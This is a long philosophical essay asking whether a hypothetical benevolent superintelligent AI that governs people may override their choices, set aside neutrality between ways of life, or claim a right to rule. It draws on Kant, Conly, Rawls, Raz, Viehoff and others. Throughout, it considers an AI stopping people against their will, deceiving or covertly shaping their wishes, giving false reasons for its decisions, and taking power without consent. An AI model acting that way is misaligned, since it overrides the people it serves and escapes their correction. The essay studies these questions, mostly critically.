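The AI also has to decide how much autonomy is worth, and ways of life differ on this. A monk may be glad to give up most of his choices to an abbot, while the sailor might rather die than live under supervision. If the AI gives autonomy the same weight for both, it imposes one view of a good life on people who disagree about it. It could instead use the weight each of them gives it. Then, if the sailor sincerely says that nothing could make up for being stopped, the AI would never stop her, and in practice she would have almost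 everything that a right to decide could give her. But she would still depend on the AI continuing to accept her valuation. If it ever concluded that she valued her freedom more than was good for her, it would have a reason to correct that too.

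## Whether overriding people is disrespectful even when the AI is right

Suppose the AI stopped the sailor after giving full weight to everything she cared about, including her wish to decide for herself. She could still complain that it had wronged her. Many philosophers would agree, because they think paternalism can wrong people by failing to respect them, even when it makes their lives go better. They disagree about what makes it disrespectful, and some of their objections apply only if the paternalist is no better a judge than the person he overrules.

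### Four accounts of the wrong

In a 1793 essay, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant imagined a government that looked after its subjects as a father looks after small children. They would have to wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. Kant called this the worst despotism imaginable, even though the ruler in his example is kind. He thought people should be free to seek happiness in whatever way seemed best to them, as long as they left others the same freedom. On this view, the AI wrongs the sailor by making itself the guardian of her happiness.

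The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin is more concerned with whose judgement prevails. By her definition, quoted in Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), one person acts paternalistically towards another if she aims to affect the other or the other's legitimate sphere of action, substitutes her own judgement or agency for the other's on matters that are properly the other's to control, and does so because she thinks her own is better. Unlike Dworkin, Shiffrin does not require the paternalist to aim at the other person's good. On this account, an AI that stops the sailor because it trusts its own judgement more than hers has taken over a decision that belonged to her.

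The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that a paternalist treats someone as less than a free and equal citizen by acting on a low view of her reasoning, willpower or control over her emotions. To override the sailor, the AI must take such a view of her.

Cholbi (2016) combines these ideas in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, but he thinks paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, not the other way round. He divides the ability to run one's life into three powers.

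| Power | What a person does with it | How an AI could intrude on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Sees some aims as worth considering | Keeps stories of solo voyages from the sailor, so that the idea never appeals to her |
| Discrimination | Weighs those aims and chooses | Tells her that the risk is 40% when it is 5% |
| Satisfaction | Carries out her choice | Disables her boat |

Cholbi thinks that, for any given aim, interfering with recognition is the hardest to justify and interfering with satisfaction is the easiest. Recognition does the most to make someone the person she is, and interfering with it shows the deepest mistrust. A conscientious paternalist should therefore interfere with the least fundamental power needed to achieve the aim. This counts heavily against a hidden ruler such as Tegmark's "Protector God", which could shape people's wishes so early that it would rarely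 have to frustrate them.

*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* disputes Cholbi's ranking. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that she does not need to survive, and doctors want to give it to her anyway. They could hypnotise her so that she never thinks about transfusions, or paralyse her so that she cannot escape. Paralysing her affects only satisfaction, but seems at least as bad as hypnotising her. Cholbi accepts that force and deception can be wrong for other reasons, so he could reply that he is ranking acts only by how paternalistic they are. That would make the ranking a less useful guide to what an AI should do.

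The same paper argues that interfering with someone's power of recognition may not be wrong if it protects his future self. A young man who starts drinking may harm his self of fifty years later, who is so different from him that this is almost like harming another person. An AI could use this argument against smoking. The argument is weaker in the sailor's case, because if she drowns, no older woman will suffer for her choice.

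### Conly's case for coercion

Conly (2013) argues in *Against Autonomy* that forcing people to do what is good for them need not be disrespectful. She thinks people value liberty because they see themselves as rational agents well suited to running their own lives, and psychology shows that they often are not. For example, people will vote for a policy that promises 90% employment and against one that accepts 10% unemployment, although the two are the same. Giving people the facts is not always enough. About a fifth of American adults smoked when she was writing, although nearly all of them knew the dangers.

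Conly concludes that autonomy often does more harm than good. When people choose badly, they lose health, money and years of life that they wanted to keep, along with choices they could have made later. She accepts that people value freedom, but weighs it against the other things they value. She also suspects that talk of respecting choices hides a harsher belief, that people who choose badly deserve what happens to them.

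Conly thinks rescuing someone can show respect for them. Suppose a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he doesn't believe a warning. Conly would pull his arm away, because letting him die would show little regard for the value of his life. A soft paternalist could agree, since the man does not know what he is drinking. More controversially, Conly claims that smokers are in much the same position, because they know the statistics but don't really apply them to themselves.

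Conly also points out that the law already restrains people for each other's benefit. For example, it stops an angry neighbour from hitting someone, and nobody thinks this insults the neighbour. She finds it strange that imposing a burden on people for their own benefit should be harder to justify than imposing one for somebody else's. She borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson in which a surgeon may amputate an unconscious man's leg to save his life, but not to save another patient. This case supports Conly's argument less than it appears to, because the man has not refused the amputation. Conly acknowledges that Thomson would respect his refusal if he were awake.

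*Against Paternalism*, published by Libertarianism.org, argues that someone who throws away a smoker's cigarettes over his protests does not respect him, even if the smoker wants to quit. Conly would answer that disrespect requires malice or a failure to recognise what someone can do. It is insulting to assume that a woman cannot balance her chequebook, because she can, but not to assume that a passer-by cannot do quantum mechanics, because he almost certainly can't.

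Critics also fear that paternalism divides people into a class that knows best and a class that obeys. Conly replies that everybody makes these mistakes, including experts and legislators. Legislators can still make good rules because they make them in advance, when they aren't being tempted. Her paternalism therefore does not need a superior class. This reply would not work for an AI ruler, which really would be superior, although the AI's greater ability would strengthen Conly's answer about insult.

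### A true judgement by a superior

The AI correctly rates the sailor's judgement below its own, so it is not being vain or prejudiced. Groll used to think that paternalism was wrong because its motive was insulting or disrespectful, but criticism by the philosophers Peter de Marneffe and David Enoch largely persuaded him to give up this view. It is hard to see how a true, well-supported belief can be a moral fault. Sheintul (2026), in *False-Belief Paternalism*, argues that the paternalist's belief helps to explain the wrong only when the paternalist underestimates the person. The assumed AI never does this, so anyone who objects to it must find some other fault.

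Quong could say that the fault is treating the sailor as less than an equal. But people don't need equal ability to have equal moral standing. The AI can think her a worse judge of ocean crossings without thinking that her life matters less. To keep his objection, Quong would have to add that acting on a low estimate of someone's ability denies her equality even when the estimate is correct. That claim is more plausible between human adults, who expect to treat each other as fit to run their own lives, than between a human and an AI that is plainly not her peer. Similarly, a chess player may feel humiliated after losing to a rival but is less likely to mind losing to a computer.

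The AI could still lower the sailor's standing among other people. A helmet law singles nobody out because it applies to every rider, but the AI assumed here would decide case by case. If it let three sailors leave the harbour and held back a fourth, everyone on the quay would know whose judgement it had rejected. This harm is real but depends on how people react, and the AI could reduce it by keeping its decisions private.

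Quong's objection applies more easily to the people who gave the AI its power. They are the sailor's equals, and they decided that she should live under supervision. If they exempted themselves, they claimed a superiority over her that they did not have. If they put themselves under the AI too, they could repeat Conly's point that everybody makes mistakes, but their willingness to give up their own choices would not entitle them to give up hers. This complaint may fade with time, since the people responsible would be dead a century later. It would also not apply if the AI had seized power without anyone's help.

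### Decisions that belong to a person

The sailor might do better to say that the decision was hers, just as a woman's garden is hers even if her neighbour would grow better roses in it. Shiffrin similarly thinks people have a proper domain simply because they are agents, and the sailor would still be an agent however clever the AI became.

Groll argues that even the idea of substituting one person's judgement for another's may depend on this kind of ownership. A hockey coach can substitute one player for another without the place having belonged to the first player. But if the AI stops the sailor, people say that it has substituted its judgement for hers, while nobody says that she has substituted hers for the AI's if she gets away, because they already assume that the decision was hers. Groll suspects that the same assumption lies behind the view, which he attributes to Enoch among others,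 that paternalism is wrong because it diminishes autonomy. We may first have to know which decisions are the sailor's before we can tell whether the AI has diminished her autonomy.

Conly replies that anyone who claims such a right owes an argument for it. Cholbi offers one. He argues that respecting someone means treating her will as authoritative because it is hers. Anyone's judgement can go wrong, so respecting it must include respecting it when it does. He borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's idea that once people have a minimum level of ability, others should not let finer differences in ability affect how they treat them. The AI could hardly avoid noticing that the sailor has worse judgement than it does, but it would have to set this aside, as judges set aside hearsay and evidence obtained by force. Forced evidence is the better comparison, because a court may refuse to hear a forced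 confession even if other evidence proves that it is true. Hearsay fits less well, because courts exclude it largely for being unreliable, and the AI's assessment of the sailor is reliable.

*The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further and argues that this protection should not depend on ability. It says liberals should protect freedom instead of autonomy, because children and animals can be free even if they cannot govern themselves by reason. The sailor would then keep her protection however much more capable the AI was. But the same principle would protect a toddler from interference as he ran towards a busy road, and a liberal who wanted to stop him would have to appeal to the good consequences of doing so.

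Groll's proposal protects only competent people. He imagines Fatima, whose doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. If her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home, he violates her property rights. If she plans to take his car and he hides his own keys, he violates no property right, but he still seems to act paternalistically. Groll thinks Rob violates her right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for her own good. Other people need her permission to do so, although friends, partners and charitable donors can often assume they have it.

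This right would be especially valuable under an AI ruler that ran most of the economy. The AI could keep the sailor ashore without touching her boat, for example by refusing to open the harbour gates or sell her food for the voyage. She does not own the gates or the food, but on Groll's account, the AI would still wrong her if it refused only for her own good.

A person does not have to be a better judge than the AI to have the right to decide for herself, but Groll leaves open where that right comes from. If people have it because they are rational creatures who set their own aims, they keep it however clever the AI is. If it exists to protect their interests, the AI could reply that it protects those interests better than they do. To answer this, Groll would have to add that people have an interest in holding the right.

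### Whether a superintelligence would meet Conly's conditions

Conly thinks New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants met all four of her conditions for coercion, including that no other method was more efficient. Nobody wants heart disease or has a particular taste for trans fats. A year-long campaign to get restaurants to stop using them voluntarily had failed, but after the ban the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to under 2%. An AI could apply the same conditions with much better information about what each person wanted and how she would react.

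A very capable AI's use of force might pass the efficiency test less often than a city government's, because the AI would have more alternatives. If it could persuade most smokers to quit, or invent a harmless cigarette, it would have little reason to ban cigarettes. But Conly rejects Dworkin's rule that society must use a less restrictive alternative even if it is very expensive. Suppose persuading a smoker and blocking his supply would work equally well, but persuasion would impose a burden of 20, mostly time and nagging, and blocking would impose a burden of 10, mostly resentment. Dworkin would choose persuasion, while Conly would block the supply. An AI that could stop people with little effort or resentment might therefore use force often.

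Conly would not let the state arrange marriages or assign careers. One reason is that even experts cannot tell who will succeed at what, as when twelve publishers rejected J. K. Rowling's first Harry Potter book. The AI assumed here would not have this problem. Her other reason is that people value looking for a partner or a vocation themselves, so taking over the search would destroy part of what they want. This reason still applies to the AI, and it also covers the sailor, who wants to make the crossing and not merely to arrive. By Conly's reasoning, the AI should probably let her sail, though it might still stop her from smoking.

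This protection lasts only as long as people value making these choices. Conly holds that no area of life is in principle beyond coercion, and she notes that romance has not always mattered so much in choosing a spouse. If people came to care less about finding their own partners, she would have less reason to object to arranged marriages.

Conly also wants paternalistic laws to come from an elected and transparent government, so that voters can change bad ones. An AI that nobody could vote out would not meet this requirement. But she defends this requirement mainly as a safeguard against error and abuse, and the AI is assumed to commit neither. To keep the requirement, she would need to show that people are entitled to control their government even when it makes no mistakes.

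### Which objections still hold

Shiffrin's and Groll's objections still hold when the AI knows better, if a competent adult's decisions belong to her regardless of who would decide best. Enoch's holds if the AI diminishes her autonomy even when it is right about her. Cholbi's also holds, because he asks the AI to defer to her will whether or not her judgement is accurate. Kant's claim that nobody may impose his own idea of happiness on someone else is unaffected too, but his comparison with children needs the further premise that an adult does not count as a child just because an AI is more intelligent. Quong's objection needs the further premise that acting on a true judgement of someone's ability can deny her equality. Without that premise, it applies only to the people who put the AI in charge.

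Cholbi and Groll both accept that a large enough benefit can justify paternalism even though it wrongs the person. On their views, the AI could be justified in stopping the sailor if her risk of death were 95% instead of 5%, but not merely because it calculated that she would be slightly better off ashore.

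## Liberal neutrality between ways of life

The AI has to decide how much a long life is worth compared with a daring one before it can conclude that the sailor would be better off ashore. Many liberals think the state should be neutral between ways of life, meaning that it must never justify using its power by claiming that one way of life is better than another. Neutrality limits the reasons a government may act on, so it also applies to measures much milder than force. An AI that taxed solo sailing, or paid people to take up gardening, would breach neutrality if it did so because it thought gardeners lived better.

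### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Suppose a city makes its nightclubs close at two in the morning so that the neighbours can sleep. The rule benefits families with young children at the expense of clubbers, so it is not neutral in its effects. But its justification is neutral, because people need sleep whatever they think of clubbing. If the council's reason were that clubbing is a shallow way to live, the same rule would breach neutrality of justification.

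Hardly any law affects every way of life equally. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls neutrality of effect unattainable, but says neutrality of justification remains a widely shared goal.

An AI would find it harder than a city council does to separate a policy's reasons from its effects, because the AI would know which clubs will close, while the council may not. The AI's reasons could still be neutral, since knowing an effect is different from acting in order to bring it about. But if two plans protected sleep equally well, and one ruined the clubs while the other ruined an early-morning fish market, the AI would have to choose without asking which way of life was better. It could let the residents vote, or toss a coin and compensate the losers.

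### Why free people disagree

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people who are free to think for themselves will always disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life worthwhile, even if they are neither stupid nor selfish. The evidence is complicated, and people weigh it differently because they have lived different lives. A woman whose father was lost at sea and a woman whose father taught her to sail may both think carefully about risk and still disagree. Since they have to live under the same laws, Rawls wanted the most basic laws to rest on reasons that both could accept as free and equal citizens.

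Jonathan Quong defends a version of this view. He told Marshall, in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, that the state owes a justification only to reasonable people, meaning those who accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. Neo-Nazis reject this, so their objections carry no weight. Under Quong's test, reasonable people must be able to accept the reason for a law, and even a true reason can fail. If a safe life is the best life, the state still may not act on that fact while reasonable people deny it. Knowing more about the good life than anyone else would therefore not help the AI meet this test.

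By this standard, the AI breaches neutrality if it stops the sailor on the grounds that a safer life is a better one, but perhaps not if it gives everyone healthcare, an income and a wide choice of work. Rawls thought people could agree on goods that are useful for almost any plan of life, including liberties, opportunities and income. A monk and a banker disagree about what money is for, but the monk can accept a guaranteed income for everyone because he can give his away.

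The AI would not be neutral if it stopped the sailor from crossing on the grounds that staying alive is useful for every plan too. She agrees that life is useful, but she thinks the crossing is worth a 5% risk of death, and careful people disagree about such trade-offs. By stopping her, the AI would override her judgment with its own ranking of the goods on the list.

Critics of Quong raise what he calls the asymmetry objection. People also disagree about justice, for instance about how heavily to tax the rich. If disagreement about the good life should stop a government from acting on its own view of it, disagreement about justice should stop it from taxing anyone, and it could hardly govern. Quong answers that reasonable people who disagree about justice still share a standard, since they are arguing about what fair cooperation between free and equal citizens requires. An atheist and a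 devout Catholic who disagree about sex before marriage may share no standard. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2014) argues that this answer fails and that every liberal who excludes disputed views of the good from politics faces the same problem.

The sailor can answer more simply that a society needs a single tax law, because one person's taxes affect everyone else, but does not need a single view about whether to cross oceans. This answer protects her self-regarding choices, though it does not settle whether a government may spend public money on opera.

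### If the AI could show who was right

Rawls's argument starts from the difficulty of the questions, and an AI might make some of them easier. If two people disagree about solitude because one thinks it damages the mind, the AI could show them the evidence. If it also found a proof that a long, quiet life is better than a short, daring one, and the sailor followed and accepted the proof, she might stay ashore without anyone forcing her to.

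She might also understand the proof and still reject it. Rawls's argument would then protect her less well, because she could no longer say that the question was too hard to settle. Quong's would protect her as before, because she still treats other people as free and equal, which is all he requires of a reasonable person. A critic could fairly ask why the law should accommodate a mistake she can now see. Quong can only answer that her status as a free and equal citizen entitles her to make it, and his critics would want an argument for that.

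The proof might instead be too long or strange for any human to follow. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, say that people can have reason to accept an AI's answer to a disputed moral question either because they have grounds for thinking it correct or because it comes from a fair democratic procedure. Schuster and Kilov doubt that anyone yet has grounds for thinking such answers correct, because nobody can check them independently. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show who is right. People can trust a system to recognise blurred faces because they have tested it on photographs of people they could identify, but no such test shows whether living daringly is worth a shorter life.

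Training an AI on many people's moral judgements does not solve this problem. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if a shared prejudice cuts each person's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a society that glorifies youth and wrongly believes that self-driving cars should endanger the old to protect the young, and an AI trained on its citizens' judgements would learn that mistake.

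Even if a benevolent AI ruler is assumed to be right about the good life, people may lack reason to believe it. An excellent record in medicine and weather forecasting would give them some reason, but that record concerns facts rather than values. A computer-checked proof of the AI's view would not be enough either. Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has read in full if a trusted program has checked each step, but only because they already accept the axioms. People who disagree about the good life would disagree about the axioms. An AI that ruled by a proof nobody could follow would be like a church whose doctrine happened to be true. An individual might be wise to believe the doctrine, but neutrality forbids a government to impose a creed on people who reasonably don't believe it.

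Schuster and Kilov suggest treating real AI systems the way democracies treat unelected officials, who work under indirect democratic control and have to give reasons that people can contest. For example, a health official who restricts smoking can point to the dangers of second-hand smoke. They insist that the reasons an AI gives must be the ones that actually produced its decision. Otherwise, an AI that restricted solo sailing because it disapproved of it could cite a neutral reason instead, such as the risk to lifeboat crews.

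People still disagree when the public is asked to propose an AI's rules. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, they agreed on most of the rules but fell into two groups that disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that aligning a language model with everyone's morality at once is impossible in principle, and that developers should make such disagreements visible instead of averaging them away.

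### Raz's case for promoting good lives

Perfectionists reject neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), they hold that some things are good in themselves, not because people want or enjoy them. They don't have to think that one kind of life is best for everyone. Friendship and understanding may both be good without either being better, so a perfectionist AI could support the lives of monks, bankers and sailors while discouraging lives it considered worthless.

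The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave perfectionism its most influential liberal form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His former student Steven Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, credits him with reconciling liberalism with the idea that the state has a duty to promote its subjects' good. Raz thought that in modern societies, people must largely shape their own lives to live well. A government should therefore secure the mental abilities people need to choose, an adequate range of different options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. It may also encourage good ways of life and discourage bad ones, for example with subsidies and taxes. An AI that followed Raz could pay for sailing schools and tax slot machines, but it would not imprison gamblers. It would probably leave the sailor alone, because a solo crossing takes skill and courage and is plausibly a worthwhile pursuit.

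Someone whose pursuits were worthless would have less protection, because Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. As Quong explained to Marshall, Raz opposed coercing people out of bad choices roughly because prison takes away their good options as well. Quong asks what Raz could say if a government learned to hypnotise people so that a bad option never crossed their minds, while they kept all their good ones. Raz could object that hypnosis is manipulation and so destroys independence. But if independence has no value to someone who would use it badly, it is hard to say what that person has lost. No human government can remove a single option so precisely, but an AI might, and a follower of Raz who wanted to forbid this would have to say that independence matters even when people choose badly.

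Quong also thinks that many perfectionist subsidies are paternalistic or manipulative. He asks why people who already have their fair share of resources would need a subsidy to choose well. Paul Billingham replies that some forms of perfectionism escape these charges. A grant to a sailing school seems innocent if many residents value the school but it would close unless all of them paid. The AI could make this grant without doubting anyone's judgement, but it would then be acting on what the residents want, which a neutral government could do too.

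### Designing AI to promote flourishing

Some AI researchers now want AI systems to help people live well, not only to avoid harm. In May 2026 a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities set out this idea in *Positive Alignment*. They compare current safety work to psychology when the field mostly studied mental illness. An assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or leave them dependent on it. The group proposes that developers choose training material that shows good judgement, and follow users over long periods to see whether they gain skill and resilience.

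The group sees the danger of paternalism and distinguishes guidance that a person has authorised to help her pursue her own longer-term goals from goals that somebody else sets for her. One man might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might choose one that holds him to his resolution to drink less. Communities could add their own values to a shared model, and a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. At the other extreme, Chinese law openly rejects neutrality by requiring generative AI to conform to the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

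The group leaves open the proposal's hardest questions about liberty: what should happen if the AI's view of a user's long-term good contradicts her own, what procedure could settle whose view counts, and who would hold anyone accountable if the system failed some groups of people. The group also concedes that no system can promote flourishing neutrally, because its designers must start from some culture's values, and that many people will find the result harmful.

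Their own proposed measures show how easily this happens. They suggest changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as early signs of flourishing. A monk who has vowed obedience might score badly on autonomy, and the sailor, forty days from the nearest person, might score badly on connection. An adviser could let each of them switch off the measure that didn't suit them. A ruler that used the same scores to decide when to step in would be enforcing a view of the good life that both of them reject.

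*Positive Alignment* warns that any central attempt to define the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. It bases this on Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered, which has little force against the AI assumed here. The distinction between authorised and imposed goals has more force, because knowing what would be good for the sailor does not give the AI her authorisation.

The group also describes models that handle moral disagreement by presenting a range of defensible answers or letting users pick a perspective. This suits an adviser, which can tell the sailor what a cautious person and an adventurous one would each say, but a ruler has to decide whether to stop the boat or let it sail.

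### Keeping people's options open

An AI might try to avoid judging ways of life by giving people as many options as possible and leaving them to choose. Researchers have a measure for this called empowerment, which is how much difference a person's actions can make to the situation she ends up in. If she faces four doors and each reliably leads to a different room, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the AI unlocks four more doors to four new rooms, it rises to 3 bits. If every door leads to the same room, it is zero. The measure doesn't depend on what is in the rooms, so it looks neutral.

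An autopilot that tries to increase a human pilot's empowerment can work against the pilot. An aircraft can go in many directions while it is in the air but almost nowhere once it lands, so an autopilot that gives too much weight to keeping options open will keep hovering when the pilot is trying to land.

The obvious fix is to count the pilot's goal as well. Suppose landing is worth 10 to her and leaves her with no options, while hovering does not advance her goal but keeps 4 bits of empowerment. If each bit is assigned a value of *w*, the autopilot will land only if 10 > 4*w*, which means *w* < 2.5. Someone has to choose *w*, and the autopilot needs information that she wants to land.

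Choosing *w* is a technical problem for an aircraft, but for a person's life it means taking a view about commitment. People who marry, have children or take religious vows give up options for something they value more. An AI with a high *w* would steer them away from these choices, and so would favour uncommitted lives over committed ones. It would also keep the sailor in port, because at sea she can do little except sail, and she could lose all her options by drowning.

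The count also depends on how the AI describes the options. Cutting an apple into eight gives someone more things to pick up, but she can no longer have a whole apple. A harbour that sells thirty colours of boat paint and forbids anyone to leave might score higher than one that sells a single colour and lets people go. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. However many such choices he has, he is hardly running his own life. And if the AI measures options by what a person believes she can do, it can raise her score by lying, for example by telling her that a broken lever opens a locked door.

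A sensible AI would protect the options that matter for most lives, such as speaking, working, travelling and leaving. These are close to Rawls's list of primary goods and Raz's adequate range of options. Choosing which options to protect requires a judgement about what matters, but people with very different aims could share that judgement.

### When the AI builds the options

Lazar argues that neutrality is harder to achieve with software than with law. A law can forbid the worst conduct and leave people free to do the rest. On a digital platform, people can do only what the designers have made possible, so the designers must decide what to include, what to make easy and whose posts to show first. Lazar thinks they also can't permit something without supporting it, because whoever supplies the means to do something is partly responsible for it. Standing back doesn't work well either, since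 the most extreme and emotional material then tends to rise to the top. He concludes that people should keep aiming for a society with room for many ways of life, even if full neutrality is out of reach.

Lazar imagines a city, Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time in a digital world whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. A sailor there could leave harbour only if somebody had designed a sea. For a real sailor, the sea already exists, so an AI that governed her only through laws could leave solo crossings unregulated. If it also ran the harbour, the insurer and the only shop selling supplies, it would have to set the opening hours, premiums and prices. It could not then deny responsibility for the result by saying that she had chosen freely, because it would have set her options.

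But an AI that has to make all these decisions can make them without ranking ways of life. It could charge the sailor what her supplies cost, base her insurance premium on the weather forecast, and open the harbour gate for her whenever it would open it for a fishing boat.

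## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

An AI that governed would make rules for whole populations and expect people to obey them. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, defines authority as the power to impose duties on other people at will. Suppose the AI orders the sailor to report her position every six hours. If it has authority over her, the order gives her a new duty, and she does wrong by ignoring it even if nobody would notice. Authority is different from force, since an AI could hold her boat in port without her owing it any obedience. Anyone who thinks the AI has a right to rule must explain how its better judgement could give her a duty to obey.

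### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz, the perfectionist who wanted governments to promote good lives, also developed an influential theory of how this could happen. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions:

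1. The normal justification thesis: people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
2. The independence condition: in the matters concerned, following those reasons well is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz thought that a legitimate order replaces the reasons the authority has already considered, as a court's verdict ends the argument between the parties. The reason is that people get the full benefit of a better judge only if they stop second-guessing it. Suppose a woman faces 100 decisions with two options each, and the AI is wrong about one of them. If she always obeys, she gets 99 right. If she instead overrules the AI the ten times she feels sure it has made a mistake, she gets only 91 right, even if its one real mistake is among the ten.

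Placani illustrates the conditions with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in such toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board, which knows more about running a marina. But if deciding on some rule herself were important to a member's autonomy, the independence condition might fail, and the board would then have no authority over her on that subject even if it judged well.

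The benevolent AI ruler meets the normal justification thesis on almost every matter, because by assumption it knows people's interests better than they do. The independence condition therefore has to provide nearly all the protection for individual liberty.

| Matter | Would she do better by following the AI? | Is it more important that she decide? | Does the AI have authority over her? |
|---|---|---|---|
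| Which side of a busy channel to sail on | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much of a medicine is safe with another | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| How much tax to pay | Yes | Not for her alone, but perhaps for citizens together | Disputed |
| Whether to cross an ocean alone | Yes, by assumption | Plausibly | Probably not |
| Whom to marry | Yes, by assumption | Yes | No |

The condition allows for a liberal limit on the AI's authority but leaves open where that limit falls. Conly could accept it and reply that deciding for oneself is seldom more important than deciding well. A follower of Kant would exclude far more choices from the AI's authority. Since the AI knows so much else, it may also know better than the sailor how much it matters that she decides for herself.

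Even so, Raz's condition protects her more than an AI that merely counted autonomy as part of her welfare would. That AI let her sail at a 5% risk of death and stopped her at 7%. Raz's condition applies to kinds of matter, so if solo crossings are hers to decide, a slightly higher risk does not give the AI authority over them. Her protection is not absolute, because a 95% risk might make the crossing a different kind of matter.

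Placani points out that people may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves, because the two have no common measure. In that case nobody can tell whether the independence condition is met. This seems to help the sailor. Raz also requires that people be able to know that both conditions are met, so the AI has no authority in matters where they cannot know this.

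### Being right and being in charge

Some philosophers think Raz gives too much weight to good judgement. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, objects that being cleverer than other people does not entitle anyone to give them orders. The sailor's dentist knows better than she does how often she should floss, so she has good reason to follow the dentist's advice. If she ignores it, she is being foolish, but she has not violated a duty to obey the dentist.

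David Estlund makes a similar point about politics in a 2008 passage that Viehoff quotes. Even if you know better than everyone else which policy is right, he says, it is far from obvious "that you may rule". He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicted whether offenders would commit more crimes. Judges could use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and more accurate predictions would not by themselves have justified letting the program determine sentences.

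But expertise sometimes seems to create a duty to obey. Viehoff imagines a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation but can direct another passenger, who ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. The helper ought to obey because he already had a general duty to try to save the patient, and the doctor knows what specific steps that duty requires.

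This suggests how Himma's objection should be limited. Someone with better judgement can tell people how to carry out duties they already have, but better judgement does not turn every good reason into a duty. An AI that knew how to stop an epidemic might therefore have some authority over people who could spread the disease. The sailor has good reasons to stay alive, but unless she owes it to someone to stay ashore, she has no existing duty that the AI could order her to carry out.

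Viehoff also separates a duty to obey experts from a reason to appoint them. Ships in a crowded harbour need a single source of directions, so a harbour master may have authority regardless of who holds the post. The town then has a reason to appoint somebody competent, and it might appoint the AI. Captains would have to obey the AI because it was harbour master, and they would owe the same obedience to a less able human in the post. If the town appointed the human by mistake, the AI would have no right to direct ships just because it would have done the job better. Nor does the AI's expertise mean that it deserves the post. Viehoff asks why society should reward expertise with an office rather than a prize.

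### Whether people could recognise the better judge

Raz required that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they would obey the right one only by luck. Placani doubts that his conditions can give them this knowledge. She argues, among other things, that when an authority passes the normal justification thesis, people have a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. Similarly, someone can decide to rely on a ladder without being convinced that it is safe. Raz could answer that an authority's legitimacy normally consists in meeting his conditions, so evidence that it meets them is evidence that it is legitimate. Placani's worry about vagueness is harder to answer, because people who cannot say what counts as following reason better cannot tell whether the AI is helping them do it.

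Viehoff's version of the problem does not depend on the details of Raz's theory. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for people's poor judgement, so it does them no good if they judge experts just as poorly. Suppose the sailor would be right 70% of the time on her own, 99% of the time if she obeyed the real AI, and 20% of the time if she obeyed an impostor. Obeying is better for her only if she picks the real one more than about 63% of the time, and that threshold rises if the impostors' advice is worse.

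A government also needs most people to recognise the same expert. Viehoff thinks this is possible for many practical skills. A man who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and people who disagree about medicine can see that one doctor's patients recover more often. But people can check somebody's moral record only against their own considered views. If two citizens disagree about how much equality matters, they will probably also disagree about who has judged it well in the past, and each may have reason to obey a different expert.

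An AI's track record could therefore answer Viehoff's objection on factual questions but not on most moral ones, since people with very different values could all check its factual forecasts. Even a perfect record would not answer Himma and Estlund, because they already grant that the expert is right and ask why that gives it a right to rule.

Viehoff mentions a partial exception for moral questions. People often have to act before they have thought a matter through. If a woman regularly finds, after thinking longer, that she agrees with what a friend said at the start, she has evidence that the friend judges better than she does under time pressure. An AI could build a similar record, but it might do so by persuading people. To rule that out, it could seal its verdicts and stay out of the discussion until people had made up their minds. If citizens who began with opposite views kept arriving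 at the sealed answer, that would be strong evidence that the AI judges well. But if they thought carefully and still disagreed, as often happens in political disputes, no single verdict could match all their conclusions.

People might instead obey the AI out of habit, without knowing that it was an expert, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff doubts that this would work in politics, because power attracts people who acquire the outward signs of authority without the expertise, and those who obey cannot tell when to stop obeying. The assumed AI has no such ambitions, so habitual obedience could be more stable under its rule. But if someone asked why she should obey, the habit would not give her a reason.

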